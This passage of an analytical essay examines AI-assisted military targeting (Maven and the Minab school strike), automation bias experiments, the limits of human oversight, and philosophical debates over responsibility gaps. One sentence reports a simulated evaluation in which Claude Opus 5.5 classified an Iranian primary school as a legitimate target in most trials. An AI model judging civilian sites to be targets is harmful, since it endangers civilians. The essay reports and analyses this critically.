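Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's software in December 2017 at Baledogle air base. The developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The investigation found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and it found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

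The second finding is stronger. The number of strikes in which the military used Maven is classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. A comparison of the years before and after Maven was introduced also reflects every other change, such as how often the United States attacked, where, and under what rules. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt claims that Maven made strikes safer, but it cannot show that Maven caused the additional harm.

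### Conflicting accounts of Maven's part in the strike

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said analysts had compiled the target list over decades, failed to notice changes in the satellite pictures and missed public information about the school. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, but the Minab compound was a fixed target that people had selected in advance.

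Bloomberg's September report gave AI a larger role. According to Erfan, officials involved in the inquiry listed over-reliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's newsletter campaigns against the Trump administration, and its headline overstates the officials' account by saying the Pentagon blames AI for the strike.

| Account | What went wrong | Maven's part |
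|---|---|---|
| Former officials and others, March (Albergotti) | Analysts missed the changes at the site | None |
| CNN's sources (The New Arab) | Staff ignored alerts to verify old intelligence again | Unclear, because the alerts were in a platform the sources did not identify as Maven |
| Officials involved in the inquiry, September (Erfan) | Old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI | Staff used it to prepare targets in minutes, and some expected it to catch bad intelligence |
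| Palantir (Erfan) | The company says it was not responsible for the data | No evidence of a fault in the software |

The first and third accounts can both be true. Analysts may have caused the error by leaving a wrong entry in the database, and other staff may have let it through because they trusted Maven to find such problems. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. If that expectation led them to check less themselves, they showed automation bias.

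The alerts that CNN's sources described are harder to reconcile with this account. If the platform repeatedly prompted staff to verify the intelligence, they had less reason to assume that nothing was wrong when Maven flagged no problem. The alerts may have come from a different program, or may have indicated only that the information was old, which would have been true of many targets.

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets independently, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Both statements could be true if Maven recommended the site and a person approved it. If the recommendation was based on the old entry, it added no evidence that the building was military, but a hurried officer could have mistaken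 it for confirmation from a second source.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". On this view, Maven met its specification, which did not include finding errors in the military's intelligence. If some of the staff who used Maven expected it to find such errors, they and Palantir disagreed about the specification. The contract might settle who was right, but it would not make the staff's reliance on Maven any safer.

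Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, puts the responsibility on the command. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. His account supports the view that the failure began long before anyone used Maven in Iran. The shortage of experienced staff also helps explain why the military would rely on software.

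It is unclear whether the school would have survived without Maven. The wrong entry would still have been in the database, and the compound would probably still have been a target. But staff working by hand could not easily have prepared 1,000 strikes in a day. A slower campaign might have reached Minab days later, when the school was closed and empty.

### Whether AI would have noticed the school

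Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, and that using more of it would have saved the children. Software can examine far more pictures and documents than a team of analysts can. Even an ordinary internet search might have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

The argument is plausible for a program connected to public sources and told to look for signs of civilian use, but it is weaker for the system the military had. An analyst noticed the school in 2019, so the military's main problem was that the information went to the wrong place. A program that read only the official database would have missed the analyst's note, as commanders did.

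A test by the evaluation company Vals also provides direct evidence against assuming that a capable language model will spot a school by itself. *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 classified a primary school in Iran as a legitimate target in 69% to 72% of the simulated trials. The simulation does not show what the model inside Maven did in February, and results may depend heavily on the information and instructions a model receives.

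Albergotti also recognises that automation could cause more deadly mistakes in total by increasing the number of strikes, as critics say of Lavender.

### What Central Command and Palantir changed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more public information to the process and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

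Palantir says the new functions can "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan takes this as a sign that the company has fixed the gap that contributed to the strike. The change shows that such a check was technically possible within months, but it does not refute Palantir's defence, because a company can improve a product after an accident without having been at fault.

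The usefulness of the new check will depend on how many false alarms it raises and whether anyone has time to investigate them. In the earlier example, 34 of 1,000 targets are out of date. Suppose Maven catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of date | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Still military | 97 | 869 | 966 |
| Total | 124 | 876 | 1,000 |

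About 78% of the flags are false alarms, but each one only takes up some of an analyst's time or, at worst, delays an attack on a real military site. At half an hour each, ten analysts could check all 124 flags in a little over six hours. However, staff who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss them, as CNN's sources say people did with the alerts before Minab. The seven outdated sites that Maven missed might also get less attention than before, because staff would assume the software had cleared them.

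Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags a school and an analyst removes the school from one strike plan, the old entry stays in the database until someone changes it, and another planner could find it there. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still worry about deadly errors from outdated intelligence.

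## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch the errors

The usual safeguard against a narrow system's errors is a person who approves each output before anyone acts on it. That person can err in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as some of Maven's users may have done before the Minab strike. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner despite correct information from the ship's computer.

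Researchers usually study both tendencies by giving people a task, offering them advice that is sometimes wrong, and recording whether they change their answers. Most participants are volunteers with no training in the work, and their mistakes harm nobody.

### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the features were partly or fully hidden, with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

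Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated switching rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted switches to right and wrong answers alike, so their results show how much people relied on advice, not how many errors they caught.

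The researchers argued that the public could stand in for the fairly junior military staff who do such work, because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ. Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

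The cadets were therefore less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice, which is some reason to be cautious about applying results from the public to soldiers. The cause of the difference is less clear, because the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and people who choose a military academy may differ from others before they receive any training. Cadets are also not experienced officers, and a 12-minute survey cannot reproduce the pressure the Patriot crews faced when they believed a missile was coming towards them.

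Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates algorithm aversion. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, so there were roughly 520 easier trials with advice. The paper's count of 516 is close to that total, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

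### Following random advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a harder task. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

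| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, participants' final answers were less accurate than a coin toss when the robot had disagreed with them. Their first answers were usually right, so the robot's disagreement was usually wrong. The robot's appearance made little difference, since people reversed 65.1% of their answers even when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

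The participants apparently took the task seriously. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them when introducing itself that it could make mistakes. But participants were unsure of their own answers (their average confidence was about 55%) and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. They could also consult only their memory of a brief image.

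The task was not meant to resemble real targeting, in which analysts can examine files and pictures. It is more relevant to a reviewer who has no time to examine them, such as the officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each person Lavender flagged. However, Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds were probably wrong.

People do not defer to machines on every question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a machine could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

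### Checking faces

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the output of a simulated face recognition system, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

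On average, participants were right 65.3% of the time before they saw the system's verdict and 78.9% afterwards. They would have scored higher still by always agreeing with the system, but they would then have caught none of its errors, so a high overall score does not show that a reviewer is a good safeguard. When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict made participants less accurate than they had been on their own.

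Participants changed their answers more often when they saw the faces for only two seconds. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 801 untrained people could spot false matches made by four commercial products. Each person judged 12 pairs without knowing what the software had concluded. They accepted 8.5% of the false matches that appeared only at loose thresholds and 21% of those that passed a much stricter one. A strict threshold removes the easy errors and leaves the closest lookalikes, which are also harder for people to catch.

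Reviewers also failed to recognise a third of the true matches. They had no time limit and the photographs were clear and taken from the front, so reviewers might do worse with street images, though trained examiners might do better. Four products had similar accuracy, but the rate at which reviewers missed errors involving the closest lookalikes varied almost twofold between them.

Information shown with a face can mislead a reviewer. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a security camera image of a suspect, along with photos of three candidates who were all presumably innocent. In one task, 110 participants identified a candidate as the criminal. Randomly assigned confidence scores changed how similar the faces looked, but not whom participants picked. In another task, participants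 most often picked the candidate whom the researchers had randomly described as having committed similar crimes. Investigators may be more careful than these participants, most of whom did badly on a test of whether they had paid attention.

### Evidence from professionals

Experienced professionals also make these errors. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an experiment in which Australian government face examiners searched lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. With longer lists, they made more false identifications and found the right person less often. The list that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams had 243 images, and the examiner chose the one ranked ninth.

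The European Commission's research service tested about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made simulated hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair, according to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). The fair system reduced gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still influenced their decisions. In interviews, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

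### How many errors remain

If a system makes *E* errors and reviewers catch a share *c* of them, then

errors remaining = *E*(1 − *c*).

In the earlier example, an agency searches a million people for 1,000 members of a group, and the system flags 900 members and 9,990 other people. The next table assumes reviewers approve all 900 correct flags.

| Share of wrong flags caught | Wrong flags approved | Share of approved flags that are wrong |
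|---|---|---|
| None | 9,990 | 92% |
| 50% | 4,995 | 85% |
| 80% | 1,998 | 69% |
| 95% | about 500 | 36% |
| 99% | about 100 | 10% |

Even when reviewers catch four in five wrong flags, most of the people whose flags they approve are innocent. Edakoth and colleagues' participants accepted 21% of the closest lookalikes and rejected a third of the true matches. Reviewers with the same error rates would approve about 2,098 wrong flags and 603 correct ones, so about 78% of the approved flags would be wrong.

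A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches 80% of the errors, both miss only 4%, or about 400 people. But if both compare the same two faces, the same lookalikes may fool them both, as can happen when police follow a face search with a photo line-up.

Reducing the software's errors can matter more than improving human review. Suppose software compares 10 million pairs of photographs, each pair showing two different people. At a threshold that produces one false match per 1,000 comparisons, it makes 10,000 false matches, and reviewers who miss 8.5% of them approve about 850. At a stricter threshold that produces one per 100,000, it makes only 100, so reviewers approve about 21 even if they miss a larger share, 21%.

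### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight rules

Governments often require a person to oversee automated decisions. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, overseers of high-risk systems are expected to understand and respond to anomalies, according to *Better together*, a paper about the law.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer objections to a bad tool by pointing to the official who has the final say, then adopt the tool without fixing its problems. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the software company can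 blame that official.

The experiments support the first part of his argument fairly well, but the second part is about how agencies behave, which an experiment on face matching cannot test. The hospital risk score fits his concern, because doctors made many of the final decisions but hardly changed the racial imbalance among enrolled patients.

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine the plan and approve or reject it.

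### A trial in which people and software did better together

The best evidence for the opposing view comes from a randomised trial at a US child protection agency. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the trial, which covered 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child being removed into foster care. They consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions when it was available.

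Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the agency did not investigate more families overall. The teams did not just investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that because the score summarised a family's history, the teams had more time to consider the new allegation and recent changes at home.

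This trial is more relevant to real decisions than the laboratory studies because hundreds of social workers were deciding about actual children. But it compared workers who had the score with workers who did not, so it shows that the software helped workers and is weaker evidence that they corrected its errors. Legal and practical constraints ruled out a third group in which the score alone decided. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the score alone would have done, and concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better.

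The result seems to conflict with Hua and colleagues' experiment, in which people aided by the system did worse than the system alone. One likely reason is that the social workers had information the software lacked, such as what the caller had just reported, while participants in the face experiment saw only the same two faces as the system. Hua and colleagues note that even in face comparison, earlier studies found that statistically combining independent human and machine judgements can be more accurate than either alone. Neither judgement influences the other, so a person does not have to decide when to defer to the system.

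### Conditions for useful review

To catch an error, a reviewer needs independent information that bears on the decision. For a face match, this might be phone records or proof that the suspect was elsewhere. A suspect's criminal record is little help in judging whether two photographs show the same person. The child protection workers also knew what information their tool used, which made it easier to see what it had left out.

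It also helps if reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, and also recommends that reviewers give written reasons whether they agree or disagree. If they only have to explain disagreement, agreeing is less work. But making a judgement first offers limited protection by itself, since Holbrook's participants did this and still reversed their judgement in most cases when the robot disagreed.

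Reviewers need enough time to look things up, and the more cases they have, the less time they have for each. At ten minutes each, the 10,890 flags in the example would take 1,815 hours, about a year's work for one person. Green says real overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Sending people only the cases the software is unsure about could save time, as *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests for face matching. This would miss an error like the one at Minab if the software treated the outdated record as certain.

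Having time to review a recommendation helps little if the reviewer cannot reject it. The social workers were free to ignore the score, and their agency did not require them to investigate a set number of high-scoring families. An officer whose superiors demand more targets may also be formally allowed to reject a recommendation, but be much less free to do so in practice. EU Policy Lab calls for clear guidance on when staff should override a recommendation.

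Reviewers also need to learn which of their decisions were wrong, which is difficult when the system rarely fails. A review of earlier studies, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An agency could mix in cases with known answers, tell reviewers afterwards which errors they missed, and use the results to estimate how many real errors they approve. If it checked only rejected cases, it would miss the errors reviewers had approved.

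## The argument over whether anyone is responsible

Philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to blame anyone for the result when reviewers miss a narrow system's error. The debate began with machines that keep learning and weapons that choose their own targets. Narrow systems raise a different difficulty, because people can measure a system's error rate in advance but cannot tell whom its errors will affect. Besides blame, a victim may want an explanation or compensation, which someone can owe without having done anything wrong.

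### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines and other products. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the owner answers for it, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer answers. An operating manual tells operators how a machine will behave, which gives them control over it and makes them responsible for using it. The argument continues:

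1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, and so change the rules they act on.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can then predict or control what the machine does in a particular case.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The system learns by trial and error, so its makers cannot remove all the errors. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

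Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to war. An imaginary aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered.

1. An army fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians.
2. The programmers cannot answer for this bombing unless they were negligent, because they built a machine to make choices they could not predict.
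3. The commander cannot answer for it, because the orders did not determine what the machine chose.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think this comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Adults who arm someone they know is not competent to use weapons are responsible for what follows, and the same would be true of commanders who use an unreliable robot.

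### Whether a known error rate closes the gap

Most narrow systems do not fit the argument well. Robodebt's averaging rule and the Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles did not change on their own. A trained program's answers can be hard to explain, but once its developers stop training it, it usually gives the same output for the same input. Under Matthias's own rule, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified.

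Sparrow also limits the argument. If a weapon's makers disclose that it may hit the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle. Officers who fire long-range artillery know that some shells will miss, and they remain responsible for the people those shells kill. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007.

Matthias is less willing to assign responsibility on the basis of a known error rate. Another of his examples is a program that looks for cancer cells, used where no experienced specialist is available. Its developers accepted more false alarms so that it would be very unlikely to miss a cancer. Matthias says the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if the program's limits were clear beforehand, and that society chose to accept the risk. He adds that a statistical fact, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best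 performance, does not settle who is responsible for a particular error.

But a known rate can reveal a great deal about the harm to come. In the earlier search for 1,000 people among a million, a 1% false positive rate meant 9,990 wrong flags among the other 999,000. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how far the total typically strays from that figure, is

√(999,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.

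The total has about a 95% chance of falling between 9,800 and 10,200. A real forecast would be less exact, because errors often cluster and the error rate in use may differ from the rate in tests. Still, the agency can roughly predict the number of victims and reduce it by raising the threshold or cancelling the search.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, explains why this kind of control is enough for responsibility. A killer operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but is obviously responsible. Himmelreich says a person controls an outcome if there is an order they can give such that:

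- if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The killer controls whether one of the captives dies, but not whether it is the first captive. Similarly, a commander who releases an autonomous weapon controls whether people are put at risk, even without controlling whom the weapon hits.

Because a commander, unlike the killer, may mean well, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and one ranger die. The leader must explain why the risk was worth taking, and may owe an apology, but deserves blame only if the decision was bad, for instance reckless. On this view, people who deploy a narrow system with a known error rate must always answer for its errors, but they are to blame only if they were wrong to accept that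 rate.

### Failures that a standard allows

Simpson and Müller examine when it is right to accept such a rate. They compare weapons with ordinary engineered products, such as bridges. An engineer must make a bridge strong enough for stated loads and weather, an inspector must check it, and drivers must obey its weight limit. The bridge's "tolerance level" is how reliable it must be, which depends on what a stronger bridge would cost, how much harm a collapse would do and to whom.

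| Why the bridge collapsed | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| A driver took a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five | The driver |
| The engineer put too much sand in the concrete | The engineer, and probably the inspector |
| The legal standard was too weak, and the engineer followed it in good faith | The public authorities |
| Rain of a kind expected once in 300 years put more force on the bridge than it had to withstand | Possibly nobody |

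Someone is normally to blame for a failure that the standard required people to prevent, but nobody is to blame for one that it allowed, because people do not deserve blame for failing to do more than they had to. Simpson and Müller call the failures that people had to prevent "inside" the tolerance level and the permitted ones "outside" it, which can confuse readers who think of a permitted error as within tolerance.

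The standard here is moral, though the law may set its own. An agency therefore cannot excuse an error just by writing it into the specification, because the agency must also have been right to accept the error.

For some products, a single failure does not show whether the product is good enough. Suppose the malaria drug mefloquine should cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. When one patient hallucinates, a regulator still needs to know how many others took the drug and how many of them hallucinated. Similarly, a wrongful arrest after a face search does not by itself show that the software's error rate was too high.

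Even if the drug company was right to sell the drug, it knew that some patients would be harmed and may owe them compensation. Simpson and Müller therefore say that the company is responsible but not blameworthy. Similarly, when a narrow system with an acceptable error rate wrongly flags someone, it may be that nobody did wrong, but that person can still have a moral claim to be paid for lost work or damaged health.

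The same reasoning applies to weapons. Simpson and Müller think it could be permissible to use robots that attack, for example, one civilian for every 100 fighters, and that nobody would then be to blame for the civilian deaths. The 10% error rate reported for Lavender would mean about eleven wrongly identified people for every 100 fighters. Engineers would still be to blame for building a weapon badly, commanders for using it outside its limits, and governments for failing to regulate it.

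### People who never agreed to the risk

Drivers choose to cross a bridge and benefit from it, whereas civilians do not choose to be near a weapon, and the army using it may not be on their side. Simpson and Müller illustrate the objection with an imaginary world based on *The Wind in the Willows*, in which only Toads own cars. The Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. They never agreed to the danger and gain nothing from it, so someone is to blame whenever a car runs one of them over.

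In reply, Simpson and Müller use a principle from the philosopher James Lenman. People who impose a risk must take all reasonable precautions for each person affected, and must be able to justify the risk to each of them. Reducing the total number of deaths is not enough. Suppose that 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. Four policies would reduce the total:

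| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Policy G makes everyone safer, so even the people who gain less have reason to accept it. If H is possible, though, it is fairer than G, because it saves as many lives and shares the risk equally.

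Simpson and Müller think robot weapons could resemble G, protecting one side's soldiers completely while reducing the danger to the other side's civilians. The civilians' risk should be compared with what they would face from human soldiers, since they are already at war. Similarly, a new dam could collapse, but the villagers below it still benefit if they are less likely to drown than they were when the river flooded naturally.

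They therefore require that the robots expose civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible.

An error rate alone is not enough to establish that a narrow system meets the first condition, because software such as Lavender can also greatly increase the number of people targeted. Robodebt also made each person who had reported their income correctly more likely to face a false debt than under the old investigations.

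The second condition is hard to apply to a classifier. A higher threshold always reduces false positives, so an agency never reaches a technical limit where it can say it has done its best. It has to decide how many missed criminals or militants to accept to spare one innocent person. The condition is easier to apply when a precaution takes little effort, such as checking whether an old military building is now a school.

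The choice between G and H is relevant to British face searches. Police chiefs went back to a looser threshold to get more leads, although searches at looser thresholds wrongly match Black women far more often than white women. A Black woman in the database benefits when police catch more criminals, but so does a white woman who is much less likely to be wrongly matched. Under Lenman's principle, police would have to justify that difference to the Black woman, and the total number of crimes solved would not be enough to do so.

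### Those who deny the gap and those who divide it

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that anyone has shown when such gaps occur. If an engineer deploys a self-driving vehicle without trying to foresee the dangers and it injures bystanders, the engineer is to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was. A gap could plausibly arise only if nobody had been careless or malicious. Careless people would still face blame and punishment, so a gap would not give them licence to be careless.

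This argument removes much of the supposed responsibility gap in these cases. The officials who launched Robodebt despite the results of their own pilot did not take due care, and neither does an organisation that never measures its error rate.

Königs also rejects Sparrow's claim that killing when nobody is responsible treats the enemy like vermin. A government could show respect for the dead in other ways, such as with a monument, and saving lives matters more than expressing respect. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that concerns nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about words, but relatives may reasonably want someone to answer for a death even if everyone took care.

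In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, so that victims' relatives would know whom to approach. But agreeing to take the blame does not mean that the person did anything wrong, and an organisation could use a volunteer to protect others who did.

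Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, arguing that practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new machines. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argue that either no one is to blame for a harm, or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the important question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable, which is close to Simpson and Müller's view.

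Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that these debates focus too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps, which can have organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones. The examples in the table come from the cases described earlier.

| Gap | What is missing | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | A wrong flag from a system with a justified error rate |
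| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to those it affects | A doctor who cannot say why a patient's risk score was low |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain the decision to the public | Police who kept no record of a face search |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job and are able to do it | Staff who expected Maven to find outdated intelligence, while its maker said this was not its responsibility |

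This division helps explain why philosophers can deny that there is a gap in blame while victims still cannot get an answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing both the technology and the organisation around it so that people keep meaningful control.

### When the software only advises

Most narrow systems make recommendations that a person approves, so that person seems the obvious one to hold responsible. Sparrow (2007) raised a difficulty with this, using the example of a fighter pilot who may have to rely on a computer to label aircraft as friendly or hostile. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for firing. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes the concern that it becomes harder to see who is responsible when people and AI work together.

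Kiener (2024) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because many people are responsible for the harm. For a decision-support system, they could include the developer, the manager who bought it, the official who set the threshold and the person who approved the output. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". As the names suggest, the first means that we don't know who is responsible, and the second means that the wrong person or machine has control.

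*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) describes a "control gap" as a difference between the control an agent has and the control it morally should have. The paper applies this to artificial agents, but the idea also suits human reviewers. An officer with 20 seconds to approve a target has the formal power to refuse but not enough time to find a reason. The officer's superiors are then at least partly responsible, since they set the time limit.

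Officers and their superiors may also welcome the arrangement. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers the most pressing ethical risk to be that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. This risk does not depend on how autonomous the software is, because people can also use a simple score to avoid responsibility.

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) goes further, arguing that a moral agent must take responsibility for any decision that affects someone's life or liberty, and that leaving it to a machine can be unjust even if human experts agree with the result. On this view, a quick signature would hardly be enough. But if software made fewer mistakes by itself than with human approval, some people would be killed or jailed for the sake of having a human decide, and they might well have preferred the more accurate machine.

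### Many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it can seem that none of them did enough to be responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Königs points out that the problem does not depend on autonomous machines. But complex technology makes it worse, because it is harder to reconstruct what each person did. The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also notes this difficulty.

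Suppose five officials independently check a target list, and each catches half of the wrong entries. About 3% of the wrong entries get past all five (0.5⁵). If one official becomes careless and catches only 10%, about 6% get through, so that official can say the carelessness made little difference. But if all five become careless, about 59% get through (0.9⁵). That is an increase of about 56 percentage points, while the increases each lapse would cause on its own add up to only 12.5.

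The officials are still responsible, because each had a duty to check and knew what the check was for. An official's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. Whoever designed the process also bears some responsibility, particularly if it encouraged each official to rely on the others. It is harder to decide how much blame each person deserves, as with the officials behind Robodebt.

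### The moral crumple zone and Uber's test car

Organisations sometimes deal with the problem of many hands by blaming the person closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand over the F/A-18 shootdown may be an example.

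The best-known case involving a self-driving car is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit her at night as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from a pedestrian crossing. The car was driving itself, with Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel as the safety driver.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. It alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements. As a result, it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

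Uber's engineers had also programmed the car to wait for one second before emergency braking, because false alarms could make it brake for no reason. At about 70 km/h, a car travels roughly 19 metres in that time. Uber disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The company had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

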